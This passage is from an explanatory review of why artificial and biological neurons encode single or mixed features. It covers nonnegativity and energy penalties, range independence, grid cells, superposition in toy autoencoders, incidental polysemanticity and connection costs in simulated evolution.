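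The simplest test trained a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons on inputs and targets that were both mixtures of six independent variables. For each neuron, the researchers measured how much of its information about the variables concerned the one it encoded most strongly. With all the constraints in place, the network formed a separate group of neurons for each variable. When the researchers removed the constraints one at a time, neurons mixed variables if nonnegativity, the activity penalty or the weight penalty was missing.

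ReLU networks with five hidden layers also separated the variables, in every layer. When the researchers cubed each input, only the later layers separated them, perhaps because early layers have to undo the cubing before any layer can represent the variables linearly. *Autoencoders*, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, gave similar results on linear and nonlinear mixtures, again only with all the constraints.

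A harder test used Shapes3D, a standard set of artificial images that vary in six properties, such as an object's color and shape. Whittington and colleagues trained a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses each image into a few noisy numbers, in this case ten. Its usual loss already discourages large values, so they added only a nonnegativity constraint and a weight penalty. Increasing the weight penalty improved the separation of the properties. They also trained several β-VAEs, a common method that puts more pressure on the numbers to be independent, and these generally scored lower on separation. Adding a ReLU, which makes the numbers nonnegative, improved the β-VAE's scores too.

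The models that separated the properties well also rebuilt the images accurately, so they didn't separate them by throwing information away. However, the scores measure selectivity for properties that the makers of the images chose, and don't test whether a person could predict the network's behavior.

Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity could explain these results, since a ReLU also sets many activations to zero. They trained the simple networks with an L1 penalty on activity at several strengths, and the variables stayed mixed. A sparsity penalty on the weights didn't separate them either.

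L1 fails here because mixing the variables slightly lowers the penalty. If two independent variables are uniform between −1 and 1 and activations can be negative, the average L1 penalty is 1 with one variable per neuron. Rotating the code by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.94. Mixing helps because both variables are almost always nonzero, just as it did for two properties that often occur together. With categories, only one is present at a time. In simulations with six categories, the L1 penalty did produce separate neurons, as did combining nonnegativity with an energy penalty.

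### A rectangular range matters more than independence

The bias in the first example depended only on the lowest value of the weighted sum, however rarely that value occurred. This suggests that separation should depend on which combinations of values are possible, and much less on how often they occur. This matters because few variables in the world are fully independent. For example, tall people tend to weigh more, and some places are more likely than others to contain food.

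Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this idea into an exact condition for linear autoencoders. Take a neuron with weights 0.8 and 0.6 again, and suppose that the two variables are uncorrelated and each still ranges from −1 to 1. The bias depends on the region that their joint values fill:

| Region of possible values | Bias of the mixed neuron | Its squared cost | Squared cost of two separate neurons |
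|---|---|---|---|
| Square with corners at (±1, ±1) | 1.4 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Disc of radius 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

In the diamond, one variable can be extreme only when the other is near zero. A neuron that mixes the two never receives two extreme values at once, so it needs a smaller bias and uses less energy than two separate neurons.

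The full condition also takes account of correlations. Let $\bar s_j$ be variable $j$ minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. The cheapest code has one variable per neuron if and only if every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more variables satisfies

$$\Big(\min_i\sum_j w_j\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle>\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

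where $i$ runs over the data points. In words, the squared bias of the mixed neuron, plus a correction for correlation, must exceed the summed squared biases of the separate neurons. The correction is negative when the parts of the mixture tend to cancel, which reduces the mixed neuron's variance and saves energy. If even one mixture breaks the inequality, the cheapest code contains some mixed neurons.

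This condition doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty, $\lambda$. For a given amount of activity per variable, the weights are smallest when the variables use perpendicular directions in the space of activations. A code with one variable per neuron already does this, so mixing can't make the weights any smaller. Changing $\lambda$ can therefore change how strongly the neurons fire without affecting whether mixing is worthwhile.

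The inequality has an equivalent geometric test. Plot the data points with their averages at the origin and draw their *convex hull*, the shape that a rubber band stretched around them would form. Then build a matrix $F$ with the squared minima $(\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)})^2$ on its diagonal and the negative covariances $-\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle$ elsewhere, and draw the set

$$E=\{y:\;y^\top F^{-1}y=1\}$$

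This set is usually an ellipse. The code that uses the least energy separates the variables if and only if the hull encloses the set. For two uncorrelated variables with minima of −1, the set is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond.

Correlation tilts and stretches the ellipse, but the ellipse's height and width depend only on the diagonal of $F$, so it always fits inside the square. Two variables can therefore be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons, as long as all four combinations of extreme values occur. Dorrell and colleagues call such variables *range independent*. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) found that a variant of range independence makes features stable in sparse dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders.

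The proof for range-independent variables works for a penalty on the average of $|z|^p$ with any $p$ above 1, not just L2. At $p=1$ (L1), which is closer to the brain's energy use, it shows only that splitting a mixed neuron doesn't increase the penalty. For example, the neuron with weights 0.8 and 0.6 has an average activation of 1.4, the same as its two replacements combined. L1 can still favor separation if activations must be nonnegative, because the rotated pair from the first example averages 2.8 in total, compared with 2 for the unrotated pair.

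To test the condition's precision, Dorrell and colleagues compared two datasets that differed by one point. With the point included, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron in the optimal network carried one variable. When they removed it, part of the ellipse lay outside the hull and some neurons mixed variables. Across many other generated datasets, the condition correctly predicted which ones would lead to one variable per neuron, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

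Nonlinear networks followed the same trend with a less exact threshold. In one experiment, a ReLU network with 25 hidden neurons received a 9-by-9 image with a single bright pixel. It had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where in that region it lay. When the researchers removed combinations of region and position from one corner of the range, neurons began to mix the two variables. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the center, had much less effect, even when it made the variables equally dependent statistically. Unlike in the linear example, removing one corner point wasn't enough to cause mixing. An autoencoder for three variables and an image model with a different kind of constraint showed the same pattern.

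### Grid cells near objects and rewards

The entorhinal cortex, a brain area important for navigation, is a natural place to test this. Each of its grid cells fires at locations that form a hexagonal lattice. Its *object-vector cells* fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. The two populations are largely separate, although one set of neurons could in principle carry both kinds of information.

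If objects can be anywhere, an animal's position in the room and its position relative to an object can occur in any combination, so the theory predicts that separate neurons will encode them. Whittington and colleagues simulated this on 16-by-16 grids with up to eight randomly placed objects. At each location, the model had to predict where it was, whether an object was present and which step led toward the nearest object. Its activity at one location, combined with a movement, also had to predict its activity at the next.

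With nonnegative activations, the model developed two populations of neurons. One had grid-like patterns that stayed the same when the objects moved, and the other responded at locations around the objects. Without nonnegativity, all the neurons had similar, irregular patterns. The theorems explain the division into two populations, but not why grid cells form hexagons.

Range may also explain why grid cells come in groups, called *modules*, with different lattice spacings. The waves $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$ never reach their minima together, because $\cos 2t$ is 1 whenever $\cos t$ is −1, so a neuron that mixes them can save energy. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and separate neurons use less energy. Dorrell and colleagues found the same difference in trained networks. They argue that grid modules stay separate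 because their frequencies are not whole multiples of one another.

Rewards are a harder case because two experiments from 2019 seemed to disagree. Boccara and colleagues found that grid patterns warped toward rewarded locations, so the cells carried information about both space and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid patterns, but the cells still encoded only space.

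Whittington and colleagues suggested that grid cells warp when location and reward are no longer independent. In their simulations, grid patterns warped toward objects that always stayed in the same places. But Dorrell and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain the experiments, because in Butler's experiment, too, some places were much more likely than others to contain a reward.

The two experiments differed in which combinations of position and reward were possible. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations. Butler's team alternated between rewarding specific locations and having the animals forage for randomly placed rewards, so position and reward were correlated, but every combination could still occur.

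Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this contrast in *recurrent* networks, whose activity at each step depends on their activity at the step before. The networks tracked their position and their displacement from a reward while moving through simulated rooms. In some rooms the reward was at one of two fixed locations, and in the rest it was at a random one. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, each neuron continued to carry only one of the two variables, and neurons began to mix them only when every room had fixed rewards. The explanation fits both animal experiments, but it came after them. A stronger test would be to vary the share of random rewards in animals and see whether the grid patterns warp only when that share reaches zero.

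The theory also suggests that some neurons appear mixed only because the analysis leaves out a variable. In another simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each neuron carried the position of one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third were mixed, because its position correlated with the positions of the other two. Dorrell and colleagues don't think this explains all mixed selectivity in the entorhinal cortex. They cite clear evidence that neurons tuned to both position and velocity actually combine the two to update the animal's estimate of where it is.

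### Limits of the theory

The proofs assume that the network reconstructs its input exactly, which gives rare data points unrealistic influence. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with four points at the corners of a square, one of which occurs only 1% of the time. With a strong penalty on reconstruction errors, the network represents all four points and separates the variables, but with a weaker penalty it reconstructs the rare point inaccurately and mixes the variables. In practice, a combination of variable values probably has to be common or important enough to be worth representing.

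The condition also assumes that the variables change the input in perpendicular directions. If two variables change it in similar directions, smaller weights can favor similar directions in the neurons' activity too. This overlap can make a network mix variables that it would otherwise separate, or separate variables that it would otherwise mix. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the condition to this case. The extended condition depends on the strength of the weight penalty, $\lambda$, which can be ignored only when the directions are perpendicular.

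Tasks that require nonlinear computation can favor mixed neurons for a different reason. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of the exactly-one-of-two problem with a third input that also indicates the answer, taking values a distance $\Delta$ apart for the two answers. When $\Delta$ is large, a ReLU network with one hidden layer gets the answer from the third input using two neurons. When $\Delta$ is small, it uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Whittington and Dorrell show that differences in energy use can explain the switch. So saving energy can also produce neurons that respond to combinations, as some prefrontal neurons do.

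All these results also assume plentiful neurons. The proofs require at least as many neurons as variables, and the simulations often had far more, such as the 188 hidden neurons for six variables. With fewer neurons than variables, a code with one variable per neuron would leave some variables out.

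## How limits on size make neurons share features

A network with fewer neurons than useful features can either leave some features out or store several in the same neurons, which causes errors when it reads them back. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to store features in shared neurons when each feature appears in few inputs. This result is the main reason to expect smaller networks to have neurons that are harder to interpret.

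### Packing features into a narrow layer

The toy model is an autoencoder. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, each of which is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A narrow layer compresses the list into $m$ activations $h$, and the same weights, transposed, rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

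$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the layer stores feature $i$. Two features don't affect each other's readout if their directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, each feature disturbs the other's readout when it is active, which is called *interference*. At most $m$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in a layer of $m$ neurons, so storing more than $m$ features causes interference.

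Without the ReLU, this error always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, and the best network stores only the $m$ most important ones. The ReLU changes this by removing any interference that pushes an inactive feature's readout below zero, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Most of the remaining errors occur when several features are active at once, which seldom happens if they are rare.

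Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of two neurons on five features. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

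The same thing happened with 400 features and 30 neurons. As the features became rarer, the number of neurons per stored feature fell from 1 to 1/2, stayed there over a wide range, and then fell further. But a network can stop storing a feature that is much rarer than the others, as happened in the pentagon when one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the other four.

The narrow layer in this model has no ReLU, so it has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were active all the time or 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons mixed features, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic.

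Evidence from larger networks is only suggestive. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges.

### Two features in one neuron

In the smallest case, one neuron represents two equally important features. The neuron stores them with opposite signs, $h=x_1-x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right.

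If both are active and $x_1$ is larger, the first output is too low by $x_2$, and the second is zero when it should be $x_2$. The squared error is then $2x_2^2$, or in general twice the square of the smaller value. For two independent uniform numbers, the smaller one has an average square of

$$\int_0^1 m^2\cdot 2(1-m)\,dm=\frac16$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the average error is $p^2/3$.

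The alternative is to use the neuron for $x_1$ alone and always predict the average, $p/2$, for $x_2$. The error is then the variance of $x_2$, which is $p/3-p^2/4$. At $p=0.1$, sharing has an error of 0.003, compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and for rare features its error is smaller by a factor of roughly $1/p$.

The threshold depends on how much a feature's value varies when it is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where an active feature always equals 1. Sharing then has an error of $2p^2$, while dropping a feature and predicting its average has an error of $p(1-p)$, so sharing has the lower error only when $p<1/3$.

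These calculations compare two codes, and neither is always the best. Shi and colleagues mention a third, which Tom McGrath found for the model without biases. It gives both features the same weight, so the neuron represents something close to their sum. This can work better than the other two codes when both features are common and important.

Sharing makes the neuron's activation ambiguous. An activation of 0.3 could mean that $x_1$ is 0.3 and $x_2$ is absent, or that $x_1$ is 0.9 and $x_2$ is 0.6. A linear readout of this neuron can recover at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so someone using a linear test could wrongly conclude that the network barely represents them.

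Weights become harder to interpret too, because a connection that helps one feature also carries signals from any others in the same neuron. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the whole model.

### When widening a layer helps

In larger models, adding neurons reduces sharing, as the two-feature case suggests, but only beyond a certain width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found this in *Emergent phases of superposition* by training the same kind of autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input.

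In narrow layers, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. The network stored one group at close to full strength and almost completely ignored the other. As the layer became wider, more features joined the first group, until the network stored all of them. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

$$m^*\sim \bar E\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar E}$$

where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265, though the formula leaves out a constant factor.

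The number of stored features per neuron was above 1 at every reported width and peaked near this transition. Widening a very narrow layer can therefore increase sharing, because the network uses the new neurons to store features it previously did not store. Extra width spreads the same features over more neurons only past the transition. A layer would need 10,000 neurons to give every feature its own.

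Other theoretical work supports the link between rarity and sharing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of similar models, and the bounds are tight when features are very rare. An earlier analysis, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), treated a layer's dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. In its model, which uses quadratic activations, Shi and colleagues explain that fractional shares can be optimal only if

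$$\frac{\langle f^4\rangle}{\langle f^2\rangle^2}>3$$

for a feature $f$ with an average of zero. The ratio is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and then uniform between −1 and 1, the ratio is $1.8/p$, so the condition holds when $p$ is below 0.6.

A network with too few neurons to handle each feature separately must share neurons or drop features, and the choice of loss can matter as much as rarity in determining which it does. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studied networks under this limit. Those trained on squared error learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When the loss raised errors to a higher power, from 2.5 to 8, the networks spread the error almost evenly over all the features, as one would expect if neurons were shared. Higher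 powers penalize a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, which makes ignoring a feature less attractive.

### Sharing by accident

A neuron can also end up representing several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, trained an autoencoder much like the one above, with at least as many neurons as features, an L1 penalty on the activations, and exactly one active feature per input.

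At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Reducing the error makes these weights grow in proportion to their size, while the L1 penalty shrinks them all at the same rate, $\lambda$. Ignoring constants and interference, a weight grows only if its size is above

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the list of feature $i$'s weights. As the network learns the feature, $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until usually only one weight is left. Each feature therefore tends to end up on the neuron to which it happened to have the strongest connection at the start. Shi and colleagues note that noise can have a similar effect to the penalty.

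Two features have the same favorite neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights to it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output keeps them apart, just as in the two-feature example, and nothing pushes either one away. Half of the collisions are of this second kind. Since there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of lasting collisions is

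$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, the formula gives four collisions, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. Getting the number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons.

The formula counts pairs of features, and a neuron with three features can contain more than one pair. This makes little difference when there are many neurons. With only 256 neurons, the formula gives 64, but random starting weights would make about 40 neurons the favorite of features with both signs. Features that lose one neuron and end up on another can add to that number. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 to 4,096 neurons and found that $n^2/4m$ was fairly accurate across that range.

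A commenter on Lecomte and colleagues' post objected that the result may depend on never showing the network two features at once. When features occur together, a shared neuron causes errors, so training favors separating them. The researchers agreed that this should be tested, but argued that most unrelated features seldom occur together in practice.

If many polysemantic neurons arise by accident, widening the network is an inefficient way to prevent them, because the number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues proposed changing the course of training instead, by copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train. They hoped each copy would keep one feature, but had not tested this.

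### Training toy models to keep features apart

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, steered training toward neurons that each represent a single feature. Their networks received 512 features compressed into 64 numbers by a fixed random projection, with an average of eight features active per input. The networks then had to recover the original 512 features using a layer with an adjustable number of ReLU neurons. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they activated each feature separately.

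Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. Networks trained at lower rates had many more polysemantic neurons. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether neurons share features. This agrees with Lecomte and colleagues' account, although the mechanism here may be different.

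The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so weak interference from other features did not activate them. Jermyn and colleagues used this to get similar results at every training speed. They started all the biases near −1, which kept the neurons inactive, and then let the biases shrink slowly until the neurons began to activate. An L1 penalty on activations could produce about as many monosemantic neurons, but it hurt accuracy if too strong and left more feature sharing if too weak.

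Giving every feature its own neuron took a layer at least eight times as wide as the 64-number input. The more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than ordinary ones of the same size at 256 to 512 neurons, and a slightly lower loss above 512, when there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the extra computation that this width required by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of compute.

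Even the most monosemantic networks kept some highly polysemantic neurons, 65 in networks with 64 input numbers and 33 in networks with 32. These neurons mostly adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs. The method also stopped working when features were common, leaving almost no monosemantic neurons once an average input contained about 128 active features, twice the number of input numbers.

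### Why activity costs and size limits differ

Saving energy favored separate neurons in the theory of Whittington and colleagues, while a shortage of neurons favors sharing. The two-feature example shows how these pressures interact. If activations can't be negative, the shared neuron needs a baseline of 1 to leave room for $x_2$, so it stores $1+x_1-x_2$. At $p=0.1$, with all readout weights of size 1, three possible codes compare as follows:

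| Code | Neurons | Squared error | Activity energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 2 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Both features in one neuron | 1 | 0.003 | 1.062 |
| One feature stored, the other dropped | 1 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

When two neurons are available, giving each feature its own neuron results in less error and uses less energy than sharing one. If the network is limited to one neuron, sharing it is best when the energy penalty is zero or very small. Once the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.027, dropping a feature becomes better than sharing. An energy penalty in a network that is too small can therefore produce a neuron that represents a single feature by making the network drop another.

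In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, an L1 penalty on the narrow layer's activations similarly removed superposition, roughly by eliminating features below a certain importance, but it raised the loss. Penalizing the weights can also reduce superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step, changed the degree of superposition, and strong decay left little of it.

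Brains face both kinds of pressure, since a neuron uses energy even when it is silent. In the earlier calculation with $r=100$, this resting energy use made a neuron that fired for three rare features more efficient than one that fired for a single rare feature. If only firing used energy, the single-feature neuron would be more efficient, with 8.1 bits per spike compared with 6.5.

In an ordinary dense layer of an artificial network, every neuron uses compute on every input, even when it is inactive. Elhage and colleagues considered the opposite extreme, a network that uses compute only on active neurons. Splitting a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature would then require no extra compute, except on inputs where the features occur together and sharing would have caused errors anyway. Mixture-of-experts models fall between these extremes because they leave most of their blocks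 idle, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition.

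## Connection costs in evolved networks

Brains need energy for spikes, but they also need space, material and energy to build and maintain axons. Longer axons usually deliver their signals later, too. If brains limit their wiring, neurons that exchange many signals should sit close together and form clusters. Penalizing connections might therefore divide an artificial network into modules that a person could study one at a time. The first thorough tests of this idea used computer simulations of evolution.

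### How short the brain's wiring is

The roundworm *C. elegans* has many of its neurons in clusters called ganglia. Eleven ganglia can be arranged in about 40 million orders, and Zurn and Bassett (2020), in *Network architectures supporting learnability*, report that the worm's actual order needs less wiring than any other. Wiring in human brains is also shorter than chance would produce. Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, estimated the connections between brain regions from MRI scans of 14 volunteers and found that almost every random network with the same connection strengths had a much higher wiring cost.

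However, the wiring could be shorter. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, used a search program to swap the positions of a network's parts while keeping all its connections. Rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex shortened the total wiring by 32%. Some of these swaps were unrealistic because they exchanged large areas with small ones, but swapping only areas of similar size still shortened it by 12.5%. In the worm, rearranging 277 individual neurons shortened the wiring by 48%, even though the ganglia are already in the best order. A later study of 280 people, *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, found that all their brains could have had shorter wiring too.

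The extra length comes from long-distance connections, which act as shortcuts. When Kaiser and Hilgetag replaced all the connections with the shortest possible ones, they saved up to 90% of the wiring, but signals then had to pass through more neurons or areas. The real networks needed close to the fewest steps possible, though their wiring was far longer than the minimum. Each additional step adds delay and noise, and a single synapse can fail to pass on a spike more than half the time. Raj and Chen found the same tradeoff in humans, where the networks with less wiring had lost most of their connections between the two halves of the brain.

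The rewired networks also had tighter clusters. The share of an area's neighbors that were connected to each other rose from 64% to 77% in the macaque network, and the equivalent share rose from 17% to 43% in the worm network. Kaiser and Hilgetag's program used no information about what the networks compute, so short wiring can produce clusters whether or not the clusters have separate functions.

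### Calculating modularity

For a network with $L$ directed connections and a given division into groups, structural modularity (Q) is

$$Q=\sum_g\left[\frac{l_g}{L}-\frac{d_g^{\text{in}}\,d_g^{\text{out}}}{L^2}\right]$$

where $l_g$ is the number of connections that start and end in group $g$, and $d_g^{\text{in}}$ and $d_g^{\text{out}}$ are the total numbers of connections that enter and leave its neurons, including those inside the group. The second term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if every neuron kept its number of connections but their endpoints were random.

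Suppose a network has 20 connections and two groups, with nine connections inside each group and one in each direction between them. Each group then has ten incoming and ten outgoing connections, so a quarter of all connections would fall inside it by chance. The actual share is 0.45, so Q is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40.

Usually nobody knows the groups in advance, so a program searches for the division with the highest Q. This search inflates Q because even a random network has some patches that are dense by chance, and these stand out more when there are fewer connections. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random networks of ten nodes and found an average Q of 0.135 with 50 connections and 0.278 with 20. He corrected for this by subtracting the average Q of comparable random networks and dividing by the standard deviation of their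 Q values.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Among the gene networks he examined, one that controls immune cell development had a higher Q (0.381) than one that controls flower development (0.318). But the immune network's Q was only 0.4 standard deviations above chance, while the flower network's was 2.9 above.

### Goals that share subproblems

Before researchers tested connection costs in evolving networks, the leading explanation for modularity was a changing environment. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated evolution with a goal that kept switching between tasks built from the same subproblems. For example, a network might first have to detect whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there is an object on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side only has to change how it combines their outputs. Kashtan and Alon found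 that switching goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly, while a constant goal produced non-modular ones. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

There is some evidence for this in nature, since bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But according to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and not in some types of network. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. Espinosa-Soto adds that modularity declines once the switching stops.

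### The retina experiment

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether a connection cost could produce modules when the goal stayed fixed. The networks received eight pixels from a simple artificial retina, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, eight of which count as objects, and the network had to detect whether both halves contained one. The correct answer is yes for 64 of the 256 possible inputs, so a network that always output no would be right 75% of the time.

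Each network had at most 14 hidden neurons in three layers and at most 106 connections. Each trial started with random networks and kept a population of 1,000. In each generation, the better networks tended to leave more copies, and random mutations added or removed connections or changed weights and biases. After 25,000 generations, the researchers examined the most accurate network from each trial. They ran 50 trials that selected only for accuracy and 50 that also selected for a low connection cost.

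The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the hidden neurons placed to minimize this sum. The program always compared networks on accuracy, but compared them on cost only a quarter of the time, because the researchers assumed that natural selection acts more strongly on performance. Including the cost every time gave similar results. The cost didn't depend on the size of the weights, so it was a kind of L0 penalty that was larger for longer connections. Unlike gradual training, evolution can handle such a penalty easily, because a mutation adds or removes a whole connection.

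| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a neuron that solved the left side and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

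For the third row, Clune and colleagues divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and checked which group each input was in. This test alone could be misleading, because the left inputs are next to one another and short connections might group them simply because they are close. The fourth row is stronger evidence that parts of the network do separate jobs, since it depends on what the neurons compute.

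Adding a connection cost also improved accuracy, so the modular networks weren't simpler only because they did less. Clune and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because there were fewer connections to tune and a mutation in one module was less likely to disrupt the other. When they searched for accurate networks with many combinations of connection cost and modularity, they found perfectly accurate ones both with and without modules. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore does little to favor modules. Among the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs, though, lower cost went with higher modularity.

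Several controls support the idea that the connection cost made the networks modular. When the program maximized a random number instead of minimizing the cost, neither Q nor accuracy rose. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one didn't produce modular networks either. A cost that counted connections without regard to length worked about as well as the original. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, so that left and right were no longer neighbors, the median Q was still 0.35.

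The adaptation results are harder to attribute to modules. Clune and colleagues started these tests with perfect networks from both groups, so the groups began with equal accuracy. But the networks evolved with a connection cost also had fewer connections to adjust, and the cost still applied during the new task. Either could have sped up adaptation.

### Reading function from wiring

In 22 of the 50 trials with a connection cost (44%), the best division into two groups did not separate the left inputs from the right. Someone who assumed that the two most densely connected groups in each network handled the two sides would have been wrong in those trials. The confidence interval for the median Q was also wide, from 0.25 to 0.45, which suggests that the trials varied a lot. The same pressure on the same task can thus lead to different organizations.

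In at least 17% of the trials (56% minus 39%), the inputs were in separate groups, but the groups did not contain a pair of neurons with the answers for the two sides. These groups may have spread each answer over several neurons or computed something else, and we can't determine which from the wiring alone.

Clune and colleagues could check this because they had built the task and knew its parts. In a network trained on text or photographs, the parts of the task are among the things researchers hope to discover. They can use densely connected groups to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what each group does.

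The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate parts. The networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Q was lower than on the original task but still well above its level in networks selected for accuracy alone. Modularity in a network therefore doesn't show that its task has separate parts. Each module might summarize the pixels it receives, but the task would give no reason to divide the pixels one way rather than another.

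Part of this increase probably arises because Q tends to be higher in sparse networks. Clune and colleagues found that networks with low connection costs had higher Q even when the networks were generated at random, without selection for any task, which agrees with Espinosa-Soto's results. The same effect must explain some of the gap between 0.42 and 0.18 in the main experiment, but it is a less plausible explanation for the neurons that solved each side perfectly.

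Wiring matched function much better on some other tasks. When networks had to solve five unrelated logic problems, each with its own inputs and output, those with a connection cost developed a separate module for each problem in nearly every trial. This is an easy case because no connections between the problems are needed. Networks with a connection cost also developed the expected modules in nearly every trial on a task with nested logic problems.

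### Hierarchy with and without modules

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues studied nested problems further. Their main task also had eight yes-or-no inputs. One way to solve it is to check whether both inputs in each of four pairs are on, then whether exactly one pair in each half passes, and finally whether both halves pass. The program scored only the final answer, so networks could solve the task in another way.

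The researchers measured hierarchy by how unevenly influence is spread among the neurons. If $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps from neuron $i$ to a neuron $j$ that it can reach, and $N$ is the number of neurons, then the influence of neuron $i$ and the hierarchy of the network are

$$C_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_j\frac{1}{d_{ij}},\qquad H=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i\big(C_{\max}-C_i\big)$$

They also counted how many of the intermediate questions could be answered from a network's neuron outputs. A question counted if a threshold on one neuron's output, or on the summed output of several neurons in the same layer, always separated the yes cases from the no cases.

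In 30 trials with a connection cost and 30 without, the networks with the cost were more modular and more hierarchical, and they computed the answers to more of the intermediate questions. Networks without the cost usually mixed all the inputs in the first layer. The cost changed how the networks solved the task, but both kinds reached similar accuracy in the end.

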